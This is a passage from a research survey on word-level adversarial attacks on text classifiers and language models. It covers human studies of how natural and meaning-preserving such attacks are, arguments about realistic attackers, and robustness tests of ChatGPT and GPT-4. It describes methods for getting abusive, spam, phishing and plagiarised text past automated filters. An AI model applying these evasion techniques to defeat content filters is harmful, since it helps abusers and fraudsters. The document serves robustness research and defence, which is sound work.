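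In 2021, the large version of BERT averaged 85.8 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 33.7 on Adversarial GLUE. RoBERTa fell from 91.4 to 50.2, and DeBERTa, the best model tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. SMART, a training method meant to make models more robust, raised RoBERTa's score on Adversarial GLUE to 53.7 but lowered BERT's to 30.3. Researchers have since tested large language models on the benchmark.

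BERT did worse than random guessing, but this mostly reflects how the benchmark was built. Most of the examples were selected because they had fooled other copies of BERT and RoBERTa, so the scores do not show how often a model would fail under a fair attack. The result for ELECTRA is more informative, because Wang and colleagues did not use it to select examples. Its score fell from 93.2 to 41.7, below RoBERTa's, so different models share many of these errors.

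### When people do the swapping

Programs might produce poor word swaps because fair ones are rare, or because the programs are bad at finding them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people make the swaps to try to find out which.

Forty-three crowd workers trained on easier exercises, then each attacked four IMDB reviews by replacing single words, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the grammar. After every change, a web page showed the confidence of the victim model, a RoBERTa classifier, and highlighted the words that most affected its prediction. Workers had to try at least 15 versions of each review, and the four reviews took them nearly two hours on average.

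This produced 170 attacked reviews, and Mozes and colleagues ran four programs on the same 170. Then 120 other people rated the sentiment of the results from 1 to 5, and another 120 rated their naturalness on the same scale. A review counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label.

| Attacker | Success (%) | Successes that kept their sentiment (%) | Average loss of naturalness (points) | Reviews with added grammar errors (%) | Average queries |
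|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 0.50 | 34.7 | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2 | 86 | −0.16 | 37.1 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 0.67 | 56.5 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 0.20 | 92.4 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 0.17 | 22.4 | 140,956 |

The naturalness and query columns cover only successful attacks that kept their sentiment. The genetic attack is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues'.

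In an earlier exercise without rules about meaning or grammar, the workers had fooled the model 86% of the time. With the rules, this fell to 48.8%, and only 58% of the reviews that fooled the model kept their original sentiment. Multiplying the two rates gives about 28% of all reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler.

The workers changed the sentiment more often than any program did, despite instructions to keep the meaning. The live feedback may have encouraged this, since the easiest way to make a model less sure that a review is negative is to write something positive. All the percentages for sentiment are a little too high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, the ones whose sentiment readers found least clear.

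Successful human and machine attacks did not differ significantly in naturalness. But fewer than 50 of the human attacks had both fooled the model and kept the original sentiment, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. TextFooler's texts lost the most naturalness, significantly more than those of the genetic attack and SememePSO.

The grammar figures come from LanguageTool, which misses many errors. By its count, people added errors to about a third of the reviews, while BAE added them to almost all. BAE apparently inserted some of BERT's word fragments as whole words. It turned "one of the dullest movies" into "one of the liest movies".

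Mozes and colleagues stress that people needed only 11 queries while programs needed hundreds or thousands, but they did not count the queries behind the highlighting, which takes one query for every word in the review. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so the true total may be close to BAE's.

The experiment shows that word swaps that fool a model while keeping the sentiment are common. Nobody asked the raters about meaning, so it doesn't show whether swaps that also keep the full meaning are common.

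### How people chose their words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed the word swaps in the reviews that had kept their sentiment. People relied much less on rare words than the programs did. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, TextFooler's substitutes were about 12 times rarer in the model's training data than the words they replaced, while people's substitutes were less than twice as rare.

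People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except the genetic attack. In an embedding space adjusted for synonyms, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.53, compared with 0.43 for TextFooler and 0.31 for BAE. That average is far below the minimum of 0.9 that TFAdjusted requires, which gives some support to Hauser and colleagues' objection that TFAdjusted rules out many acceptable swaps. But some of the human swaps were unacceptable, such as "worst" to "best" and "bad" to "great".

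The workers mostly changed words near the beginning and end of a review, as TextFooler and SememePSO also did. They did not noticeably start with the highlighted words, but reviews in which they replaced more important words were somewhat more likely to fool the model. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin also report that people targeted words with a sentiment value slightly more than the programs did. Such words made up 23% of the words people replaced and 20% of those TextFooler replaced, but only the difference between people and BAE was statistically significant.

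### Nine attacks and 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of the three studies. It surveyed 378 adults, 136 of them native or bilingual speakers of English. The texts came from attacks on sentiment models for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, and none was longer than 50 words. The nine attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE, SememePSO, two newer genetic attacks (FGA and IGA), and a 2018 attack by Kuleshov and colleagues.

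The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They read four more altered texts. This time they learned how many words had changed and had to pick exactly that many.
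3. They compared the same four texts with the originals, and said whether the changes had added grammar errors and preserved the meaning. The answers for meaning were "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) and "yes" (4).

Dyrmishi and colleagues call a text valid if readers give it the original label. Readers did so for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They say in their summary that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but readers also disagreed with the label of 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

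| Attack | Right label (%) | Called computer-altered (%) | Changed words found, number known (%) | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 39.4 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| SememePSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
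| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8 | 21.4 | – | 3.44 | – |

Readers chose the correct label significantly less often for texts altered by the attacks in the upper half of the table, from BAE to PWWS, than for unaltered texts. The difference was not significant for the other four attacks, but TextFooler's figure of 85.9% comes from 192 judgments, so the test could have missed a real drop of a few points.

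BAE and CLARE kept the label little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Both take their words from language models, whose suggestions need not be synonyms. Readers were also less suspicious of these two attacks than of most others. By contrast, Kuleshov and colleagues' attack nearly always kept the label, but readers often noticed the tampering. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no attack that was best on every criterion.

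The comparison between attacks is not quite even, because FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words, while the survey included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed. The researchers also tried to sample small and large changes equally. As a result, about 78% of the judgments of altered texts in the first part were of texts with more than 15% of their words changed, which Wang and colleagues would have discarded. Readers grew more suspicious as more words changed, so the survey probably overstates how suspicious typical attacks look. The share of changed words made no clear difference to whether readers gave the right label. Which words change presumably matters more, since turning a single "bad" into "good" can be enough to change the label readers give.

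### What made readers suspicious

Readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. If both kinds of text count equally, they were right 69% of the time, close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues had found for TextFooler on MR. Here too, the readers knew that some of the texts had been altered, so someone reading reviews in ordinary life would probably notice less.

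When readers knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of them. The attacks had changed about 23% of the words, so readers did a little over twice as well as they would have by picking words at random. When they didn't know the number, they found 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they suspected.

Suspicion depended heavily on clarity. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which was barely above the rate for unaltered texts. People with professional English were more suspicious than native speakers (64.6% compared with 57.0%).

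In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, texts in which readers saw grammar errors seemed less suspicious than texts in which they saw none, and readers seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed. The researchers conclude that perceived grammar errors do not explain why a text looks unnatural.

More likely, they read the answers the wrong way round. The question was whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means the reader saw no errors. If the figures for errors are really figures for correct grammar, the puzzle disappears, because readers would have suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought correct. The results for individual attacks would also agree across the two kinds of test. CLARE, which supposedly had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone, would have the fewest, and it also added the fewest when readers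 compared its texts with the originals.

### Why TextFooler keeps the label but not the meaning

Hauser and colleagues had estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning, yet readers in the 2023 survey gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the right label. These results are compatible, as the survey's own ratings show. The same readers gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, midway between "somehow" and "almost".

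For example, in one review that Mozes and colleagues used, the reviewer recommends the film to anyone who has trouble sleeping, calls it "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" and ends by going back to a nap. TextFooler replaced one word, "dullest", with "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from negative to positive. Almost anyone who saw this swap in an 11-word fragment like those that Hauser and colleagues used would say that it destroys the meaning. But readers of the whole review gave its sentiment an average score of 1.0, the most negative possible.

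A single bad word swap can change what a text says, but readers will still give the text the same label as long as the remaining words support that label. If an attack turns two of a review's seven critical words into praise, the review contradicts itself, but most readers will still take it as negative. The participants who labelled the texts also did not see the originals, so they could not tell that a detail had changed.

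If this explanation is right, attacks should keep the label more often in longer texts, where more of the original opinion is left. The two studies' results fit this. On whole IMDB reviews, 82% of BAE's successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 55.4% on texts of up to 50 words. The figures were 82% and 63.5% for SememePSO, and 93% and 85.9% for TextFooler. But the studies also differed in other ways, including the share of words changed and how they scored ambiguous texts.

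The kind of bad swap also matters. TextFooler's embeddings push antonyms apart, so its bad swaps tend to blur an opinion rather than reverse it. There are exceptions. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found "worst" changed to "greatest" in a review that still kept its sentiment. BAE has less protection against opposites. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) prints a film review in which BAE changed "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" to "nevertheless satisfied", so the classifier's new answer was correct.

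Most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment therefore do expose errors in the model, but these errors occur on odd or inconsistent reviews and do not show that the model would fail on a faithful paraphrase.

### Tasks in which the details decide the label

Most of this evidence comes from sentiment classification, where a text can change a lot and still keep its label. Asthana and colleagues compared sentiment with the detection of abusive comments. They had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 texts from a dozen attacks, including several that misspell words. About 81% of the abusive comments kept their label. In one, TextFooler had replaced "moron" with "cretin", which made the classifier label the comment non-toxic although it was no less insulting.

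On the three sentiment datasets, 48% to 52% of the texts kept their label, far below the other studies' results. Part of the gap arises because a text with a middling rating usually counted as having lost its label, whereas Mozes and colleagues had left such texts out.

The workers may also have favoured the upper end of the scale. Every abusive comment in the test was originally toxic, so a habit of giving high ratings would make the toxic label look preserved. In the sentiment test, the same habit would make labels look preserved for positive texts and changed for negative ones, and the average could end up near 50%. Ratings of unaltered texts would have revealed such a habit, but Asthana and colleagues report none, so their figures are weaker evidence than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

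Bad word swaps matter much more in some tasks than in others. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) covers attacks on programs that grade generated text. When TextFooler altered good responses, human annotators called 65% of the results bad. Low grades for those responses are correct, because the program should penalise awkward or wrong words.

Attacks change facts just as easily. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a competition in attacking text classifiers, where the altered texts had to keep their original message. Human scorers found that only 11% did. One attack changed "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid".

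Several later studies have readers judge label, meaning and naturalness separately, though usually with far fewer readers than the 378 in the 2023 study. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* used two evaluators, and *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four. *TaeBench* (2024), on toxic comments, counts a text as natural if a person could plausibly have written it, even in "internet language" that breaks school grammar rules, so many misspellings count as natural.

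Work on mathematical reasoning shows the same separation. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that score chains of reasoning, and three experts checked 500 altered chains without knowing which attack had produced them. One attack, step-inflation, kept the final answer in 99.2% of its chains and the reasoning sound in 96.4%. Replacing human readers with a language model is risky, at least for judging whether an attack has produced harmful content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

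## The dispute over what a real attacker needs, 2018 to 2025

In the 2023 survey, readers thought a computer had altered about 60% of the attacked texts. How much that matters depends on whether the attacker needs to avoid suspicion. Researchers have argued about this since 2018, when the debate was mainly about images.

### Five kinds of attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines the claim that defences against tiny changes to inputs make systems more secure. It defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it resembles another input. It groups attackers by what they can submit.

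| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that commands a voice assistant |
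| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, which must deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so the pirate can make obvious changes to the video. A spammer has more freedom and can write a new message from scratch. Someone trying to make a chat model break its rules can often submit anything.

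Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an unnoticeable change, and found none. They accept that a subtle attack may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can usually make an obvious one. For example, researchers often imagined someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but the same person could knock the sign over.

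They also tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes. When they altered only the background, leaving every digit readable, the defended model misclassified every image. Its robustness to small changes did not extend to an attacker who only had to preserve the content.

In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they increase a model's errors on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with the others about how much this matters, and argues in a separate passage that the number of errors is less important than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them.

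Most of these examples involve images, but the argument also applies to the usual word-swapping attack, which starts from a random test text and must stay close to it. Gilmer and colleagues recommend either modelling a plausible attacker or presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. As a good example, they cite a study of spam filters that dealt with deliberate misspellings because spammers were already using them.

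### What attackers do in practice

Being unable to think of an attacker who needs subtlety is weak evidence that none exists. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for actual cases. In July 2022, a security company's phishing detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 web pages imitating the most commonly targeted sites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring a company's logo or leaving it out.

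Apruzzese and colleagues admit that a finished page does not show how someone designed it, so they can't rule out more sophisticated methods. Their sample also contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss any attack successful enough to make the detector confident that the page was safe. The study shows that crude attacks are common and sometimes work, but not that subtle ones are rare.

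They also describe how Facebook fights spam. Its content classifiers, the type of model that researchers usually attack, are the last of four layers. The others check for automated behaviour, improperly obtained access and unusual activity. Someone who submits hundreds of versions of a post in a short time may therefore be blocked before the classifiers check the wording, and usually won't learn which layer was responsible. Attacks such as TextFooler need many queries and the model's confidence after each one, and an attacker on Facebook can get neither.

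### Attacks on security filters

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied this criticism to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They say that researchers use adversarial texts for four purposes:

- **security**, to reveal how someone could abuse a system in use;
- **evaluation**, to test how a model copes with varied inputs;
- **explanation**, to learn what a model's decisions depend on;
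- **data augmentation**, to provide extra training examples.

Each purpose calls for different rules. Small, careful changes make sense for training data, but someone posting abuse only needs the post to get through and the insult to stay clear. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers claim to study security while following rules suited to the other purposes. Only three of the eleven attack papers they surveyed used a security-related dataset, covering fake news or hate speech. The rest used tasks such as sentiment analysis and entailment.

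For security research, they would put fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries ahead of small changes and good English. They concede that spam and fake news work better when fluent, so this ranking applies when the goals conflict.

Chen and colleagues then built Advbench, a collection of ten datasets, and attacked a BERT model trained on each. The attacks had access only to the model's decisions, not its confidence. They compared five published attacks with their own method, ROCKET, which applies a few simple, visible changes based partly on what real users do. The table gives the main results, using the stronger of two settings for DeepWordBug.

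| Dataset | What the model detects | TextFooler (%) | DeepWordBug (%) | BERT-Attack (%) | ROCKET (%) | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Unreliable news | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 3,967 | 300 |
| SATNews | Satirical news | 2.9 | 1.9 | 30.6 | 4.4 | 5,102 | 324 |
| Amazon-LB | Unverified reviews | 9.0 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 38.7 | 1,625 | 219 |
| CGFake | Computer-generated reviews | 18.2 | 68.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 401 | 37 |
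| HSOL | Abusive tweets | 10.4 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 139 | 19 |
| Jigsaw2018 | Toxic comments | 12.5 | 57.6 | 40.4 | 64.2 | 451 | 79 |
| Enron | Spam | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 2,955 | 57 |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4,336 | 60 |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 23.9 | 79.9 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 141 | 21 |
| FAS | Sensitive information | 17.4 | 77.6 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 306 | 53 |

ROCKET has the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, while BERT-Attack has the highest on five. The case for ROCKET is that it used 6 to 72 times fewer queries than BERT-Attack and preserved the message much better. Three annotators rated whether the harmful message survived, from 0 (lost) to 2 (fully preserved). On the two toxic-language datasets, ROCKET averaged 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35.

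Dividing a rating by two gives the share of messages that survived, with half credit for ambiguous ones. Multiplying this share by the success rate roughly estimates how often an attack gets a message past the filter intact. For abusive tweets, the result is about 72% for ROCKET, 44% for DeepWordBug and 10% for BERT-Attack. ROCKET also comes first on all four datasets with such ratings, the other two being the sets of reviews. These estimates support Chen and colleagues' conclusion better than the success rates alone do.

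The comparison puts TextFooler and BERT-Attack at a disadvantage, though, because both rely on the confidence scores that Chen and colleagues withheld. Withholding the scores may be realistic, but the results then do not show how well the attacks work under the conditions they were designed for.

ROCKET is not entirely realistic either. On the tweets, which average 14 words, its changes amounted to 1,083 characters, compared with 22 for BERT-Attack. Ordinary Twitter accounts were limited to 280 characters per post at the time, so a typical result would have been too long. Some of the datasets are also doubtful tests of security. The satirical articles come from sites that openly call themselves satire, so their writers have no need to evade a detector.

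Not all the results are alarming. On spam, the oldest real-world case, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. But every attack in the test had to alter an existing message, and spammers can write new ones.

Query counts can also be a misleading measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The two-person winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but did not finish until day 42, partly because they waited to see how others were doing. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. An attacker who wants results soon might prefer the second approach.

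The choice of attack also affects which defences look effective. Chen and colleagues tested a defence by Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues that replaces unusually rare words with common ones. On the tweets, it restored the right answer for 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks but only 13% of ROCKET's and 1% of DeepWordBug's. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing defences can't handle simple attacks, but they tested only this defence. A spelling checker would have been a more obvious choice against misspellings.

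### When the message has to persuade

An attacker often needs to convince people as well as get past a filter. In their 2023 survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that many language systems interact with people, so an effective attack on them also has to produce natural text. In a 2025 essay, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi argues that a clumsy phishing email will get few clicks even if the filter misses it, that an oddly worded fake headline will make people doubt the story, and that visibly altered abuse won't convince moderators.

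The argument is strongest for phishing and fake news, which work only if the reader believes them. It is weaker for abuse, because the target can understand a disguised insult and the harm may be done before a moderator sees it. Dyrmishi also gives the example of an attack that turns a statement of hatred into one of love, which fools the model but defeats the attacker's purpose. Chen and colleagues too make preserving the message a first priority, but they disagree with Dyrmishi about how much it matters that the text looks natural.

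The survey used reviews of films and businesses, and it didn't measure whether suspicion would stop a person from clicking a link or believing a story.

Dyrmishi notes that the study predates the surge in large language models, which write fluent, convincing text. A phisher who can easily generate a new, natural-sounding message may no longer have to choose between fooling the filter and persuading the reader.

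### Spam and a plagiarised essay

Consider a spammer advertising cheap watches, and a student who has copied an essay and wants to get it past a plagiarism checker and then a teacher. They need quite different things:

| Demand | Spammer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a given text | No, any message will do | Yes, the copied essay |
| Preserve the meaning | Only the offer and how to respond | Most of it, since mistakes cost marks |
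| Use correct grammar | Helpful | Usually necessary |
| Avoid looking altered | Helpful, especially if the buyer needs to trust the seller | Necessary |
| Stay close to the original wording | No | No, a close match is what the checker looks for |

A test that rejects every misspelling would miss much of what the spammer might do, while one that allows misspellings would overstate the danger from the student. Gilmer and colleagues' categories also don't fully cover the student's case, because they treat preserving given content and avoiding suspicion as separate constraints, and the essay has to do both.

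Word-swapping attacks come closer to the student's problem than the spammer's. But a teacher would catch many of the texts they produce, judging by tests in which readers caught more than half of TextFooler's. Most of these attacks must also keep the overall wording similar to the original, which neither the student nor the spammer has any reason to do.

### Training on unrealistic examples

Training a model on the output of an attack nobody would use might still protect it against attacks that people do use. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic attacks would save time, because the realistic attacks they studied took between about 4 and 22,650 times as long to produce an example.

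For text, they treated DeepWordBug's misspellings as unrealistic and the word swaps of TextFooler and PWWS as realistic. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, once on ordinary texts and then for four rounds on texts altered by either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. The table shows its accuracy on ordinary texts and under the two word-swapping attacks.

| Dataset | Trained on | Ordinary texts (%) | Under TextFooler (%) | Under PWWS (%) |
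|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary texts only | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary texts only | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| AG News | Ordinary texts only | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

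PWWS is the fairer test, because neither model had trained on it. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave between 36% and 56% of the protection that training on TextFooler gave. More training on misspellings didn't help, and after up to 20 rounds those models still hadn't caught up.

To find out why, the researchers examined the model's internal representations of the texts. The two attacks shifted these representations in similar directions, which may explain why training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave some protection against TextFooler. But the representations of TextFooler's texts were more spread out, so this training did not fix many of the weaknesses that TextFooler exploits.

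The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are open to dispute. Dyrmishi and colleagues count synonym swaps as realistic because they supposedly meet four constraints set out by Morris and colleagues, who had found that TextFooler often violates them. As further evidence, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the attacks' outputs through LanguageTool, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks and 7.3% of TextFooler's. This shows that DeepWordBug's misspellings are easy to detect, but it doesn't show that TextFooler's synonyms are right, because a wrong synonym is still spelt correctly.

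Chen and colleagues would swap the labels, since they consider misspellings typical of real attackers and synonym swaps impractical. For them, the useful experiment would train on TextFooler and test on DeepWordBug, but the results don't include it. The reported experiment shows that training on one kind of change protects only partly against another, whichever is more realistic.

The scores may also overstate the benefit of training on TextFooler. They are calculated as if the original label were correct for every altered text, so a model can score higher by predicting that label even when it no longer applies.

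The results were different outside language. To detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the researchers trained on unrealistic examples that broke the basic rules of network data. This protected completely against the realistic attack they tested, as did training on realistic examples. For malware, unrealistic examples gave little or no protection. Their value therefore depends on the task, and for text they seem to be a partial substitute for realistic ones.

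### A research problem or a threat

Researchers may want to know why these methods work even if few attackers would use them. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences against adversarial examples, discusses a classic demonstration that alters a picture of a cat so that a model calls it guacamole. He says this is no real threat but reveals something fundamental about how easily machine learning models fail. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that errors found by a search are still errors and worth removing if possible.

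For a company, the question is whether removing them is worth the cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) try to answer it in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one gives up z of that accuracy, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

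(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = p × A. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The cost of training it makes the case harder still. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should look first at other protections.

That conclusion depends heavily on what an attack costs. If a successful attack does k times as much damage as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

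z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model would be worth having even if it lost almost 48 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts.

In practice, adversarial training also gives much less protection than the formula assumes. On Rotten Tomatoes, training on TextFooler examples raised accuracy under that attack by 12.2 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.2. If all errors count equally, attacks would have to make up about 21% of the inputs before this training did more good than harm. That share is implausible for film reviews, but perhaps not for a spam filter.

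### Tests that start from the model

The attacker's needs matter less in evaluation, which aims to find where a model fails. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) followed up their earlier paper with *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, which presents a toolkit called RobTest. They object to judging a model by a single attack, because a model may handle wrong word endings but fail on typos. RobTest covers eight types of change to the input and labels each as likely to come from ordinary users, attackers or both.

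| Type of change | Level | Ordinary users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Character | Yes | Yes |
| Look-alike characters | Character | Yes | Yes |
| Phonetic spellings | Character | Yes | Yes |
| Synonyms | Word | Yes | No |
| Words that fit the context | Word | Yes | No |
| Different word endings | Word | Yes | No |
| Different sentence structure | Sentence | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant added text | Sentence | No | Yes |

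For each text and each amount of change, the program generates at least 100 versions. It reports an average score, which is the share of versions the model gets right, and a worst-case score, which counts a text only if the model gets every version right. The worst-case score is close to what an attack success rate measures. When the program made random typos at the lowest level of change, a RoBERTa model averaged 90.1% on film-review sentences, but its worst-case score was 35.5%. Someone who keeps trying typos will therefore often find an error, even though a user's occasional typo will rarely cause one.

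Chen and colleagues also had people check samples from three kinds of attack. They found only 20.0% of the synonym-based texts, 25.5% of the context-based ones and 31.5% of those with typos valid. They treat a text as invalid if its label or its meaning has changed. Instead of filtering such texts out with a similarity threshold, which can also reject realistic typos, they give heavily altered texts less weight. The score starts at the highest level of change and moves down:

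new score = β × previous score + (1 − β) × score at this level

With β = 0.5, the lowest level counts for half of the final score, the next for a quarter, and so on. From the lowest level up, the worst-case scores for typos are 35.5, 13.5, 2.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a final score of 21.4. A larger β would give heavily altered texts more weight, though the paper says the opposite.

In their tests, the amount of change predicted human judgments of validity better than sentence similarity, grammar or fluency did. It is still a rough guide, since the survey of 378 readers found no clear link between the share of words changed and whether a text kept its label.

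People can also write the tests themselves, so there is no original text whose meaning an attack could change. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) treats a model like software and tests one ability at a time. A tester might write the template "The [food] was not [good]" and fill it with five dishes and four words of praise, which gives 20 negative sentences. Other tests change a sentence in a way that should not affect the model's answer, such as replacing one person's name with another, or in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction, such as adding a complaint. In each case, the tester knows what should happen without asking readers to label every sentence.

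Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues released in 2019, is a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool a model. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote hypotheses until the model got one wrong. Other people then checked that the label was correct. The researchers ran three rounds, each with a stronger model. Writers could use any reasoning they liked, so the examples test more than synonyms or spelling.

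Neither method shows how often a model will fail in use. CheckList tests only the abilities that someone thought to test, and Adversarial NLI consists largely of examples chosen because a particular model got them wrong. Chen and colleagues also object that fixed datasets cover a limited range of weaknesses, whereas a program can keep generating new tests for each model.

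## Realism in attacks on large language models, 2023 to 2026

The first adversarial tests of large language models also used fixed datasets. Models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, follow written instructions, so researchers could easily reuse older benchmarks by asking a model to label a review or compare two sentences, without first training it on the task. The ability to follow instructions also made possible attacks that do not start from a text with a right answer, and the questions about meaning and naturalness have to be framed differently for those attacks.

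### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on Adversarial GLUE

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and nine other models on the 576 development examples of Adversarial GLUE, because the larger test set was not public. ChatGPT did best on all five tasks, with failure rates from 18.0% on QQP to 39.9% on SST-2.

They call these figures attack success rates, but each one matches a whole number of errors out of all the examples for its task, such as 59 out of 148 for SST-2. The figures therefore seem to include texts that ChatGPT would have got wrong without any attack. Some labels are also doubtful. ChatGPT called "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" negative, which counted as an error, though the sentence hardly expresses an opinion.

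Later in 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the full AdvGLUE test set, most of which people had checked. Four of the team had helped build AdvGLUE. The team then made a second set, AdvGLUE++, by running five word-level attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, against the smaller open models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The table gives average accuracy.

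| Model | Unaltered texts (%) | Adversarial GLUE (%) | AdvGLUE++, by model attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the benchmark's public ranking | 92.7 | 65.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 49.2 to 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 55.6 to 63.3 |

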